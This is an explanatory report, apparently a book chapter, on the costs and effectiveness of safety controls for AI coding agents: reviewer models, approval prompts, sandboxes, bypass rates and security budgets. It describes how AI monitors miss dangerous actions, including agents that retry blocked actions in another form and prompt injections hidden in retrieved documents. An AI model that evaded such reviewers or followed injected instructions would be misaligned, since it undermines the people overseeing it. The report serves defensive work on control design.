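r·(1 − b) / (1 − b + k·b)

The fraction to the right of r is the share of expected damage that occurs while the control is on. This table applies the formula to the two controls:

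| Control | Equal risk | Bypassers' work is 10 times as risky | Bypassers' work is a tenth as risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% recall, 60% bypass | 36% | 6% | 78% |
| 60% recall, 10% bypass | 54% | 28% | 59% |

If the riskiest users bypass the controls, both controls lose much of their value, and the 90% control loses almost all of it. If people bypass the controls only when little can go wrong, the 90% control is the better choice despite its high bypass rate.

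The surveys give conflicting evidence on which case is more realistic. Salerno and colleagues found that 76.6% of respondents checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 30.8% were more careful at work than on personal projects. That suggests people relax mainly when the stakes are low. But Wu and colleagues found that the 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, reported approving six of seven kinds of action without close review more often. Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to review actions less and showed no sign of using more safeguards to compensate.

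The second survey is more worrying because it compares different people's reported habits, while the first is mostly about what makes each person more careful. A developer who is more careful with deletions than with file reads can still approve more deletions without close review than a colleague does. However, approving without close review differs from switching a control off, and developers on safety-critical projects may have other protections that the survey did not record.

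*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports of agents harming files and finds that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them, or 28%. Those 80 cases alone are not evidence that bypassing prompts makes damage more likely. In Anthropic's figures, about a quarter of sessions ran without prompts. If that share held across all sessions, a similar share of incidents would be expected even if turning prompts off made no difference. The comparison is rough, because the reports may come from a different mix of tools and tasks.

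### Measuring bypass in one team

A team can measure its own bypass rate from settings, session modes and logs. Each misses something that another can catch.

Settings files show which permission rules people have written. Claude Code saves permanent approvals in .claude/settings.local.json at the project root, according to Anthropic's documentation. The tool's /permissions command lists each rule and its source file. Codex keeps similar exceptions in its config.toml and .rules files. A short script run on developers' machines can count how many people have at least one rule that allows every shell command, any interpreter, or a tool such as "find" that can start other programs.

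The script should report the type of rule but not its text, because a saved command may contain a password or key. Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* describes a scan of about 46,500 published software packages. Of the 428 that included a Claude Code settings file, 30 had credentials in one, and some of those credentials were in the rules.

Because auto mode suspends broad rules, the team also needs to record the mode each session starts in and any later switches. A developer may start with prompts on and turn them off after the tenth interruption. Sessions inside a strong sandbox belong in a separate category, because if the sandbox is the control that matters, running without prompts does not bypass it.

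Logs show what the agent did while a control was off. Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey reported logging or auditing agent actions, so many teams would have to start by collecting this data. Here is an invented month for a team whose reviewer model has a recall of 90%:

| What the team counts | Total | With the control off | Bypass rate | Effective protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
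| Sessions | 2,000 | 300 | 15% | 77% |
| All actions | 80,000 | 30,000 | 38% | 56% |
| Actions that change live systems | 200 | 120 | 60% | 36% |

All three rates describe the same team in the same month. If most of the possible damage comes from changes to live systems, the last row is the best estimate of the team's protection. A team that counted only sessions would think it had about twice as much protection as it does.

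To find unapproved agents, the team has to look in places such as expense claims and network traffic to AI services. People will answer the team's questions more honestly if it doesn't punish them for what it finds, because a developer who expects punishment can move to a personal laptop that the company cannot monitor.

The team should also ask a sample of people who bypassed controls why they did it, and track the delays and false stops that might have led them to. OpenAI monitors how often Codex requests a review, how often the reviewer refuses, how much delay it adds and how often users overrule it. If bypassing increases soon after one of these measures does, friction is a likely cause.

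The month-long trial suggested earlier, with auto mode turned on for a random half of the developers, would provide stronger evidence if it also measured bypass rates. A small team may not get a clear answer, though. With 20 developers in each half, if 10 bypassed controls without auto mode and 5 did with it, the difference could easily be due to chance, so the team would need to run the trial for longer or combine its results with those of other teams.

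## Making the secure way of working the cheapest

When a team forbids bypasses, developers in a hurry tend to find new ones. A team that finds many bypasses can also make the protected way of working quicker and easier than the unprotected one. Some of these changes take months, such as removing stored keys from every build system. Others, such as choosing a different default setting, take minutes, so most teams should start with the settings.

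### The default setting

A default applies to everyone who doesn't change it. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. On 22 October it announced that most other Claude apps would follow. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan and cloud provider when a person opens a session in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Sessions still start with manual approval in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law.

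The new default mainly affects people who had never chosen a mode. Developers who had set a different default keep it, though Anthropic asks some of them once whether they want to switch. Before the change, about a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. If those sessions stayed that way and all the others moved from manual approval to auto mode, the share of dangerous commands stopped would rise from about 10% to 67% (0.75 × 89%), based on the recall rates in Anthropic's experiment.

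Anthropic also made auto mode easy to reach when a developer is most likely to lose patience. The prompt for a shell command now includes the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode". Turning off all checks takes more effort, because developers have to enable that mode with a start-up option or in their own settings, and Claude Code ignores attempts to enable it in a project's settings file. However, developers change modes by pressing a key combination repeatedly, so anyone who has enabled both modes passes through the one without checks on the way to auto mode.

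Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, has sandboxed the agent's shell commands by default since version 1.14. They can't write outside the project, contact the network or change the folder where git keeps its records. An agent that needs more access asks the user and gives a reason. It can never ask to change git's folder, because git runs scripts from there outside the sandbox.

Such requests take time, and Anthropic calls sandboxing "high-maintenance" because somebody has to configure each new capability. Claude Code now automates part of that work. The agent lists the websites a command needs, the reviewer model checks the list along with the command, and the sandbox allows access to those sites for that command only.

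An administrator can set Claude Code's default for a whole organisation with one managed setting, but handling the exceptions takes longer. Scripts that run Claude Code unattended now start in manual mode unless someone specifies another mode, and Claude Code then denies any action that needs approval. If a team has ten such scripts and each takes 20 minutes to fix, the change costs about $330.

A protective default may also make people less careful. This matters little for shell commands, because people catch few dangerous ones even when prompted. It matters more where the default offers no protection. For example, Zed's sandbox doesn't cover its file-editing tool, so a malicious agent could add a build script that runs with full access the next time the developer compiles the project. A developer who thinks the sandbox covers everything has less reason to read that edit. A team can write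 rules that force a prompt, even in auto mode, for the few actions a person should always see.

### Who pays for the check

In the original example, the control was worth $1.53 per action to the company but left the developer about 5 cents worse off. Most of the developer's cost was the 5-cent check. If the company pays for the check, the developer loses only 0.4 cents per action. If the false-stop rate also drops from 1% to 0.4%, the developer gains 0.8 cents per action and no longer has a reason to switch the control off.

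Anthropic stopped charging subscribers for the reviewer model on 7 August, a week before it changed the default. On Enterprise plans and cloud accounts, where companies pay by usage, reviews still count towards token usage unless the server performs them as part of the agent's normal requests. If a company's own network gateway strips out the server's results, Claude Code goes back to sending separate review requests, and Anthropic bills some accounts for them.

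Free reviews still take time, and the delay usually costs more than the fee did. But a fee shows up on a bill or uses up an allowance, whereas a developer may never notice a three-second delay while the agent works alone.

A vendor that pays for checks could later leave customers to pay for them. If a developer's agents trigger 200 reviews each working day at 0.9 cents each, the reviews cost $450 over 250 working days, as much as 53 interruptions by approval prompts. The reviews would still be worth buying, but some developers would turn them off if the charge came out of their project's budget. A company can avoid this by paying for reviews out of a central security budget from the start.

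### Harmless commands allowed in advance

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company configures its coding agent for its own staff. Developers can change ordinary settings but not the "requirements" that administrators enforce. One requirement limits Codex to sandboxed modes, which rules out full access. The network policy lets Codex contact known sites, blocks a public text-sharing site, and requires approval for unfamiliar destinations.

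Within those limits, OpenAI removes checks from routine work. Its rules let Codex view pull requests and inspect a server cluster without approval, even outside the sandbox. The rules specify the subcommand as well as the program, so the rule for viewing pull requests doesn't also allow merging them.

A rule like this saves money when the check it replaces costs more than the losses the check prevents. At the earlier rates, a model review costs about 5.4 cents, including false stops, and catches about 90% of dangerous actions. Skipping the review therefore saves money if the command's expected damage is below 6 cents per use. With an average loss of $2,000, that means fewer than about one dangerous use in 33,000. For a command that agents run 2,000 times a month, the rule would save about $108 a month in review costs and might take 15 minutes to write. The equivalent threshold for manual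 prompts was about $62, so cheap model reviews remove most of the economic case for broad rules.

Even a narrow rule can expose credentials. One of OpenAI's published examples allows every command that starts with "kubectl get", including ones that print the cluster's stored passwords and keys. The rule is safe only if the developer's account can't read those passwords and keys.

Rules that match a command's text are better for skipping checks than for blocking actions. Zed points out that an agent barred from running git can still call it through another shell, a variable, a script or Python.

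Central configuration also saves each developer from repeating the same work. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, used managed settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Its platform engineering manager, Evan Magnussen, told Vorwerck that staff had previously maintained lists of approved commands by hand, but Claude Code still rejected several commands joined together. An administrator can also list the company's code repositories and storage services in auto mode's settings. According to Anthropic, repeated blocks usually mean that the reviewer lacks such information, so one central entry can prevent the same mistaken block for everyone.

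However, a central rule can block unusual but legitimate work for everyone at once. In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) measured this for pnpm, a program that installs JavaScript packages. An optional pnpm policy rejects a release if it has weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier release of the same package. The policy blocked the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages and 7.6% of a sample of recently updated ones. One legitimate security fix that a maintainer had published by hand caused 14 of the 16 failures among popular packages.

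Of the 4,516 public projects that had enabled the policy, 994 had added an exception for that fix. If each exception took 15 minutes, developers spent about $25,000 making the same correction, which a company with a central list could make once. OpenAI tests different configurations on different teams and checks its logs for how often the network sandbox blocks or prompts. This should reveal such mistakes before they affect everyone.

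### Fewer alarms and more missed bugs

A tool that raises too many false alarms may lose its users. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, give this reason for making OpenAI's code reviewer less sensitive. The reviewer comments on proposed changes, and OpenAI accepted what it calls "modestly reduced recall" so that more of the comments would be correct. The value of showing one comment is

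q·S − V − (1−q)·F

where q is the probability that the comment is correct, S is what a correct comment saves, V is the cost of checking it, and F is the extra cost of a false alarm. The comment is worth showing if q is greater than (V + F)/(S + F).

Suppose a comment takes five minutes to check, which costs $8.33, and a false alarm costs another $2 in lost patience. For a minor fault that would cost $15 to repair later, the reviewer should be at least 61% sure before commenting. For a $100 bug, 10% is enough, and for a change that could delete the $168,000 database, one in 16,000 is enough. The argument for fewer alarms therefore applies to ordinary bugs, and a team that uses one threshold for everything will miss warnings about disasters.

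OpenAI lets teams adjust the threshold with written instructions for a project or for part of one. With only a few lines, a team can make the reviewer more sensitive for the folder that holds database migrations than for the rest of the code.

Developers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This is only a rough measure of accuracy, because a developer may ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one. Trębacz and colleagues don't report how many people would have switched off a noisier version. Lowering recall from 90% to 80% increases effective protection, by the earlier formula, if it raises use from 80% to more than 90% of changes.

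The balance between catching mistakes and avoiding false alarms also depends on who deals with the false alarms. When OpenAI uses automated checks to train its models, it prioritizes catching mistakes, because no developer has to read the false alarms. Similarly, more false alarms are acceptable from a reviewer that returns its denials to the agent, which can then try another method, than from one that interrupts people.

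Even an accurate reviewer can make teams complacent. OpenAI warns that they may come to treat a review without comments as a guarantee of safety. OpenAI reports fewer merged changes that later need bug fixes, but gives no figures.

### Certificates that renew themselves

The largest example of making security cheaper and easier comes from the web. A web certificate lets a browser verify a site's identity and encrypt the connection. Site owners used to have to buy one, prove they controlled the site, install the certificate by hand, and repeat the process before it expired, while leaving the site unencrypted took no work.

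Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit service that issued its first certificate in September 2015, made certificates free and automated the steps. A program on the web server requests a certificate and proves that it controls the site, for example by publishing a file that Let's Encrypt specifies. The program then installs the certificate and renews it before it expires.

Let's Encrypt reports that the encrypted share of web connections worldwide rose from below 30% to about 80% in roughly five years and has stayed there since. In the United States it is close to 95%. Aas (2025), in *A Note from our Executive Director*, gives a higher starting figure of 39% and does not attribute the whole increase to Let's Encrypt. Chrome also encouraged encryption when it began labelling unencrypted pages "Not secure" in 2018. But many site owners clearly preferred Let's Encrypt's free, automated certificates, which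 W3Techs (2026) found on 65.3% of the websites whose certificate issuer it could identify.

Let's Encrypt then used the lifetime of its certificates to encourage automation. According to Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, it chose 90 days because this was short enough to favour automatic renewal but still long enough for people to renew by hand. This table assumes that each manual renewal takes 30 minutes, or $50:

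| Certificate lifetime | Renewals a year | Yearly cost by hand |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 1 | $50 |
| 90 days | 4 | $200 |
| 45 days | 8 | $400 |
| 6 days | 61 | $3,050 |

If automatic renewal takes two hours to set up, it costs $200 once, whatever the lifetime, so shorter lifetimes raise costs only for people who renew by hand.

Let's Encrypt offers six-day certificates as an option. It will cut its default certificate lifetime to 64 days in February 2027 and 45 days in February 2028, before an industry limit of 47 days takes effect in March 2029. heise online's *Web PKI* predicts that most administrators will notice little, because their software will handle the more frequent renewals.

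Few tools for automatic renewal existed in 2015, so a six-day limit then would have kept many sites from using encryption at all. A team that wants short-lived cloud credentials should likewise get automatic renewal working first.

Free certificates, like free model reviews, depend on someone else paying. Let's Encrypt relies on sponsors and donors, and worries that people who never have to think about its service may not support it.

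### Publishing without a stored key

Software teams use a build system to test and publish their code automatically. Traditionally, they stored a long-lived key there so that the system could log in to a cloud provider or package registry. Newer build systems can use short-lived tokens instead. A project owner first tells the registry which build job may publish the project. When that job runs, the build service gives it a signed statement of its identity. The registry checks the statement against its records and issues a token. Cloud providers accept the same kind of statement.

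If setting this up takes 30 minutes, it costs $50 per project. Replacing a stored key four times a year, at 15 minutes each time, costs $100 a year. The secure method is therefore cheaper within the first year for a team that would otherwise replace its keys on that schedule. A team that stores a key once and never replaces it spends almost nothing until the key leaks.

That may be why adoption is incomplete. PyPI (2025), the main registry for Python libraries, counted more than 50,000 projects using this method, which it calls trusted publishing. But just over 20% of the files uploaded in a year were published this way.

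The same identity statement can replace the long-lived keys that developers use to sign software. Sigstore, a free signing service, issues a short-lived certificate, so the developer has no key to protect. Sigstore had recorded 46 million signatures within 13 months of its public release in 2021, according to *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025). An automated build can produce many signatures, so this total doesn't show how many projects use the service.

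According to Sigstore, PyPI projects that use trusted publishing with the standard GitHub publishing tool get signed records without changing anything. In Santos-Grueiro's samples of regularly updated packages, 40% of those on PyPI had such a record for at least one release. On Maven Central, a registry for Java libraries, only about 0.1% of releases had the optional Sigstore signature, but 99% of packages had a traditional signature, which the registry requires. Requiring signatures produced the highest rate of the three, but it left maintainers with keys to manage.

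Making the secure way to publish easier does not protect a project if the old way still works. In March 2026, an attacker took over the account of the lead maintainer of axios, a popular JavaScript library, and published two malicious versions. Such an attacker can publish directly, without using the build system. In Santos-Grueiro's survey of attacked npm packages, 17.5% had previously published a release with stronger evidence of its origin. Once the new way works, a team should therefore revoke the old publishing keys, which takes minutes and limits what a thief can do.

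### Netflix's paved road

Netflix applied the same idea across the whole company. In *Security for High Velocity Engineering*, Chan describes the "paved road", a practice he developed as Netflix's head of security. A central team offers ready-made, well-supported solutions to common problems, and other teams may choose whether to use them.

In late 2011, Chan kept finding passwords and keys in Netflix's code. The company had no good place to store them, and each team would have invented its own if he had asked developers to remove them. So his team first extended an existing encryption service to store secrets, then encouraged developers to use it, and only then began reporting secrets in code as faults.

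Netflix later built a shared gateway that handles logins for its applications. *The Show Must Go On* (Hasnain, 2021) quotes Netflix as saying that a typical team could go from an empty project to a working, protected application in under ten minutes. The automation and lighter security review saved "days, if not weeks" per application. Developers adopted the gateway mainly because their work reached users sooner.

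In *Productizing Security For Leverage and Scale*, Thomas (2022) gives the same ten-minute figure and credits much of it to the developer productivity group. His slides give no adoption rate, so the evidence that teams widely chose the gateway is anecdotal.

If two engineers spend six months building such a system, at about 1,000 hours each, it costs $200,000. If it saves two working days per application, or $1,600, the time savings alone cover that cost after 125 applications. A smaller company will usually do better with a template from its cloud provider.

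Teams could also automate permissions. McPeak, a security engineer at Netflix, observed that developers often grant very broad permissions because they focus on working fast, and that manually reviewing every policy would slow delivery. Netflix instead collected data on how each application behaved. A team could do the same for an agent by recording which permissions its token uses for a month and removing the rest. The team would need a quick way to restore permissions, since a month of records could miss the access needed by a job that runs once a year.

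Paved roads can also fail. Thomas mentions a secure storage service at Netflix that failed because it did not solve developers' actual problem. He warns that automating a bad process makes it worse, and that teams with unusual needs can quickly feel shut out. For such teams, a separate cloud account with no customer data may be safer than an exception to the main rules.

### Delays that nobody has to wait for

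Some delays are worth keeping because they prevent losses that no check catches. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 41 malicious releases that attackers published with stolen credentials. A rule that refuses any release less than a day old would have kept out 36 of them.

This protection costs little because the agent installs the previous version and carries on. Waiting out a 24-hour delay would cost $480 at $20 an hour. Urgent security fixes are the exception, and a person can allow them by name. If that takes 15 minutes once a month, it costs $300 a year.

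Since version 11, pnpm has applied a one-day delay by default, but it installs a newer release if it can't find one old enough. A team that wants the full protection has to set the delay explicitly.

Railway's 48-hour undo period similarly lets an agent delete a volume and continue at once, while giving people time to notice a mistake and recover the data. Requiring approval would make the agent wait before every deletion, whereas the undo period adds only the cost of storing the deleted data for two days.

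## A worked budget for one team

Suppose a team has sandboxed its agents and narrowed their credentials, and must now decide which actions to check at the sandbox's edge. The agents take 100,000 actions a month, and 7,200 of those actions leave the sandbox, the same share as in the snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues. The budget leaves out the cost of the sandbox and any damage inside it, because neither depends on which check the team adds.

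| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous share of actions leaving the sandbox | 1 in 2,000 | Assumed |
| Average loss from a dangerous action | $5,000 | Assumed |
| Approval prompt | 30 seconds at $100 an hour, or $0.83 | Assumed |
| Recall of prompts | 13.6% | Measured on paid testers |
| Model review | 1 cent | Assumed |
| Recall of reviewer model | 83% | Measured on 52 real actions |
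| False stops by reviewer model | 0.4%, at $1 each | Rate measured, cost assumed |
| Careful human review | 5 minutes, or $8.33 | Assumed |
| Recall of careful review | 80% | Assumed |

The measured rates all come from Anthropic, and the share of actions leaving the sandbox comes from OpenAI, so no single team produced all of these numbers.

### The monthly bill

With no checks, the team can expect 3.6 dangerous actions a month, which cost $18,000. This table compares four ways of reducing that loss:

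| Plan | Cost of checks | Loss prevented | Loss remaining | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | $0 | $0 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| Prompt for every action | $6,000 | $2,448 | $15,552 | $21,552 |
| Careful human review of every action | $60,000 | $14,400 | $3,600 | $63,600 |
| Reviewer model | $101 | $14,940 | $3,060 | $3,161 |
| Reviewer model, plus careful review of the 72 riskiest actions | $701 | $16,572 | $1,428 | $2,129 |

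Prompting for everything takes 60 hours of developers' time a month and leaves the team worse off than having no checks. The figure of 30 seconds per prompt is also a low estimate, because it assumes that a developer is nearby and the agent hardly waits. At the earlier estimate of $8.47 per interruption, the prompts would cost about $61,000 a month.

The reviewer model costs $72 for the reviews and $29 for about 29 false stops. At the higher estimates from earlier, 3.3 seconds of delay per review and $3.82 per false stop, the total would be about $314, which is still only about 2% of the $14,940 in costs that the reviewer prevents.

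Careful human review of the 72 riskiest actions costs $600. If two-thirds of the loss that the reviewer model misses, or $2,040, comes from those actions, human reviewers who catch 80% of it save $1,632. This saving depends on choosing the right 72 actions, because a random 1% of actions would contain only about $31 of the remaining loss, and reviewing them would save about $24.

The 80% figure is the weakest assumption in the budget. Anthropic's testers stopped only about 5% of the commands its model had missed. However, they were answering routine prompts, not spending five minutes on a request they knew to be risky. Careful review breaks even if people catch at least 29% of the dangerous actions among the 72, but nobody appears to have measured whether they do.

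### Where each control starts to pay

Prompts alone break even at an expected loss of $6.13 per prompted action ($0.83 divided by 13.6%). This team's expected loss is $2.50 per action.

When a reviewer model is already in place, a prompt helps only if the person stops something the model allows. This happened with 6 of the 1,053 planted commands (0.57%). At $0.83 each, prompts break even when the expected loss per action, before either check, is about $146 ($0.83 ÷ 0.57%). For this team, adding prompts would cost $6,000 a month and prevent about $103 of loss.

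The next table converts each break-even point into an average loss (keeping the danger rate at 1 in 2,000) and a danger rate (keeping the average loss at $5,000).

| Control | Expected loss per action | Average loss | Danger rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer model | $0.017 | $34 | 1 in 296,000 |
| Careful review of the 72, after the reviewer model | $0.92 | $1,840 | 1 in 5,400 |
| Prompts alone | $6.13 | $12,300 | 1 in 820 |
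| Prompts on everything, after the reviewer model | $146 | $292,500 | 1 in 34 |

The reviewer model would still be worth using if the team had overestimated the average loss by a factor of 100, but careful review would stop being worth its cost if the loss were only a little over a third of the estimate.

A better reviewer model would also reduce the value of careful review. At 94% recall, or a 6% miss rate, careful review would prevent too little loss to justify its $600 monthly cost. Anthropic reports that its model's miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7% after a two-week pilot with Apollo Research, an AI safety company. At a 7% miss rate, careful review would save the team only $72 a month after that cost. Anthropic warns against assuming the same rate on real work, so the team should keep the human review until its own tests support dropping it.

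### Why the layers don't multiply

Multiplying the miss rates of several checks gives their combined miss rate only if the checks make unrelated mistakes. In that case, two checks that each miss 17% of dangerous actions would together miss 2.9%, and three would miss 0.5%.

Reviewers often make the same mistakes, however. Suppose one dangerous action in ten looks harmless to every reviewer model, perhaps because the damage is hidden inside an ordinary script. A reviewer with 83% recall then catches about 92% of the rest. Adding a second reviewer cuts the miss rate from 17% to 10.5%, and a third cuts it to just over 10%. In this team's budget, the second reviewer would prevent another $1,162 in losses a month, but the third would prevent only $90, less than the $101 it costs.

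*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives two reasons why AI checks might fail together, which are that they come from the same model family or that they all handle the same language badly. Its simulation, which uses illustrative detection rates, also includes attacks that some layers cannot detect. Checking the user's input lowers the success rate of prompt injections hidden in retrieved documents only from 80% to 76%, because the check does not cover those documents. Unauthorised document retrieval gets past every classifier in the simulation, and only access control stops it. The input and output checks wrongly block 4.9% of harmless requests.

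*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) recommends measuring how much the agent's errors overlap with its reviewers' errors, and notes that using different models may help but costs more. A team can measure this overlap by sending the same planted commands to both checks. The value of the second check is the unprotected loss multiplied by the share of commands that only it stops (0.57% in the example above). If the team had assumed that people's mistakes were unrelated to the model's, it would have put the break-even point for adding prompts at $56 instead of $146.

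Retries cause a different error. An agent can retry a blocked action in another form, so a log of blocked actions overstates the harm prevented. If one blocked action in ten later gets through this way, the reviewer model prevents $1,494 less harm each month. In tests described in *agent-risk* (2026), counting every refusal as final would have led a team to accept a gate that failed in live runs. The paper proposes restoring the agent to the moment of refusal and letting it continue in a test environment, which took 15% as many agent calls as testing both gates live.

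### Which assumption changes the decision

This table shows each control's monthly saving after its own cost. Loss and danger rate share a row because only their product matters.

| Assumption changed | Reviewer model | Careful review of the 72 | Prompts on everything, with no reviewer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +$14,839 | +$1,032 | −$3,552 |
| Loss or danger rate a fifth as high | +$2,887 | −$274 | −$5,510 |
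| Loss or danger rate four times as high | +$59,659 | +$5,928 | +$3,792 |
| A quarter of actions bypass all checks | +$11,129 | +$774 | −$2,664 |
| Careful reviewers catch 20% | +$14,839 | −$192 | −$3,552 |

The reviewer model is worth having in every row. Careful review is the closest decision. If limiting the agents' access with narrower credentials cut the average loss from $5,000 to $1,000, the team should stop paying for careful review.

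If losses are four times as high, prompts save money on their own, but the reviewer model saves about 16 times as much. Adding prompts to the reviewer model would cost $6,000 and prevent only about $410 in losses.

Bypass changes what the team should do next, but not which controls in this table are worthwhile. Each percentage point of bypass costs the team about $159 a month, so cutting bypass from 25% to 5% would save about $3,200 a month, three times the gain from careful review. If the bypassers' actions were ten times as dangerous as everyone else's, and the total unprotected loss were still $18,000, the reviewer model would prevent about $3,400 of that loss instead of $11,200.

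### The Gordon–Loeb limit

The budget so far compares individual controls. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a company should spend on security in total. In their model, a company chooses its spending z to maximise

(v − S(z))·D − z

Here v is the chance that an attack succeeds without extra spending, S(z) is the chance after spending z, and D is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that someone attempts one. The company should keep spending until the next dollar prevents only one dollar of expected loss.

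The answer depends on how quickly spending reduces risk. One simple curve is S(z) = v/(1 + αz), where a larger α means that each dollar achieves more. If E is the expected loss without extra spending (v·D), the best amount to spend is

(√(αE) − 1)/α

provided that αE is greater than 1. Otherwise, the company should spend nothing. For example, if the first $1,000 halves an expected loss of $18,000, α is 1/1,000 and the best amount is about $3,240, or 18% of the expected loss. With this curve, the share never exceeds 25%. Gordon and Loeb studied two broader families of curves and proved that for both of them the best amount is always below 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37%.

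For this team, the limit is 37% of $18,000, or about $6,600. Prompting for everything costs $6,000, which is under the limit but still loses money. The recommended plan costs $701, or about 4% of the $18,000. Under certain conditions, the limit is the most a team should spend, but it isn't a target, and staying under it doesn't prove that a particular control is worth buying.

Those conditions exclude several things that matter for agents. In the model, each extra dollar reduces risk a little, but by less than the dollar before it. The model includes no new fixed costs, but a half-built credential broker protects nothing. It also assumes that attackers don't respond to the defences and that the company considers only average losses. Gordon and Loeb explicitly exclude catastrophic losses.

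Gordon and Loeb left open whether the 37% limit applied to other curves that met their conditions. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, showed that it does not. He used a curve on which a fixed sum b removes the risk completely:

S(z) = v·(1 − z/b)^k, for z up to b

For a given k, the best amount to spend can reach ((k − 1)/k)^(k − 1) of the expected loss. This maximum is 44% when k is 3 and approaches 50% as k falls towards 2. A small adjustment makes the curve meet all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions. Dropping one technical requirement about the curve's smoothness allows k to approach 1 and the maximum to approach 100%.

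Removing powerful keys can follow a curve of this kind. Suppose the expected loss is $18,000, split evenly across ten keys, and each key costs $1,700 to replace. Each replacement saves a net $100, so the team should replace all ten for $17,000, or 94% of the expected loss. A manager who limited spending to 37% of the expected loss would leave more than half of the keys in place.

According to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov proved that the limit holds for a large range of curves. But *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who also chooses how much to invest, and finds that a defender may rationally spend up to the entire potential loss. The original model also assumes that the chance of an attack is constant. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment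 under clustered attacks* (2025) drops that assumption, and the rise in attacks in autumn 2026 is also a reason to doubt it.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* applies the limit to agents and describes spending more than a third of the expected harm as over-insurance. This is too strict as a general rule. A team that exceeds 37% should check whether it is paying a large fixed cost or removing a risk completely, since either can justify the extra spending.

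### A cap for losses the company can't absorb

Suppose the $5,000 average comes mainly from rare disasters, with one dangerous action in 40 deleting a database at a cost of $168,000 and the others costing about $820 each. Without checks, the team would lose a database about once a year. If the recommended plan catches deletions at the same rate as other losses, the team would lose one about every 12 years. The chance of losing at least one database over five years would still be about one in three.

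A company that can pay $168,000 may accept this. Suppose the agents also hold a key that could expose every customer's records. The exposure would cost $50 million, enough to end the company, and each action outside the sandbox has a one in 100 million chance of causing it. This adds only $3,600 a month to the expected loss, but the team can't check the estimate. By the rule of three, it would need 300 million actions without an incident to support a rate that low, which would take almost 3,500 years at 7,200 actions a month.

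*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) approaches such risks by setting the highest total chance of disaster that an operator will accept. Additional actions can never lower that chance, so the tolerance fixes a maximum number of actions. In the simplest case, with a constant chance e per action and a tolerance ε, the maximum is

ln(1 − ε) / ln(1 − e)

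or roughly ε/e when both are small. If each action has a one-in-a-million chance of ruining the company and the owners will accept a total chance of 1%, the agents may take about 10,000 actions. This team would reach that number in six weeks.

The practical answer is to take away the permission. If no agent can read all the customer records, the team doesn't need to know how often one would misuse them. Where an agent needs some dangerous access, a hard limit can reduce the worst-case damage. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents that manage server clusters, limits how many changes each agent can make per time window and how much it can spend. If an agent can delete only one customer's data per hour, people have time to stop it before it deletes a second customer's.

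### Running the budget as an error budget

Some of the team's estimates will be wrong, so it needs a rule for when to tighten or relax its controls. Reliability engineers, who keep large online services running, use an error budget for this. Google's *Embracing Risk* explains that extra reliability costs money for spare machines and takes engineers away from building features. Google therefore chooses a level of failure it can tolerate.

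In *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), a service that promises 99.9% success and receives a million requests in four weeks has an error budget of 1,000 failures. If it exceeds that budget, the team stops all releases except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service meets its target again. A single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget requires a written review with at least one top-priority repair. Google Cloud describes blocking releases as a last resort, after earlier steps that start with an automatic alert and then a request for the developers' help.

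In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) apply the idea to the quality of agents' decisions. Agents gain autonomy while the budget lasts and lose it as errors use the budget up. Their studies classify failures, tools and deployments but don't test whether this rule reduces losses.

A four-week window is too short for the team in the example. The team expects $1,428 of remaining loss a month, so one ordinary $5,000 incident would exceed three months' allowance. Over a year, it expects between three and four such incidents. If the team sets its limit at six incidents a year and its estimates are correct, it will exceed that limit by chance in about one year in 17, so a seventh incident is good evidence that something has changed.

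When the team exceeds its limit, it should restrict only the kind of action that caused the losses. Stopping every agent would halt useful work, and requiring approval for every action would cost $6,000 a month for very little protection. Under Thurgood's policy, a freeze is not a punishment, and the team should treat its restrictions the same way so that people keep reporting incidents.

### Tiers and expiry dates

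To restrict one kind of action, the team needs to have sorted its actions beforehand. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* sorts them by what they do and where:

| Action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose a change | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person merges it |
| Make a change | Automatic | Automatic, with a notice | Approval |
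| Delete | Approval | Approval | Forbidden |

This is a sensible starting point, though requiring approval for every deletion in development is probably too strict. If the team can rebuild a test database for a few dollars, the possible loss is smaller than the $8.33 cost of a careful review. The tiers should reflect how easily the team can reverse an action. Whether the action is a deletion is only a rough guide to that, since sending an email or publishing a key is also irreversible.

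*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by reversibility and impact. Fixed rules first block the forbidden actions and then allow the safe ones, and a person decides the rest. Broad categories block too much harmless work, while very fine ones take a lot of effort to maintain. In this team's budget, the reviewer model would handle most of the actions the rules don't settle, and people would see only the 72 riskiest. Each of the other 7,128 carries about 14 cents of remaining loss, so spending 83 cents to ask a person about it would lose money even if people never made a mistake.

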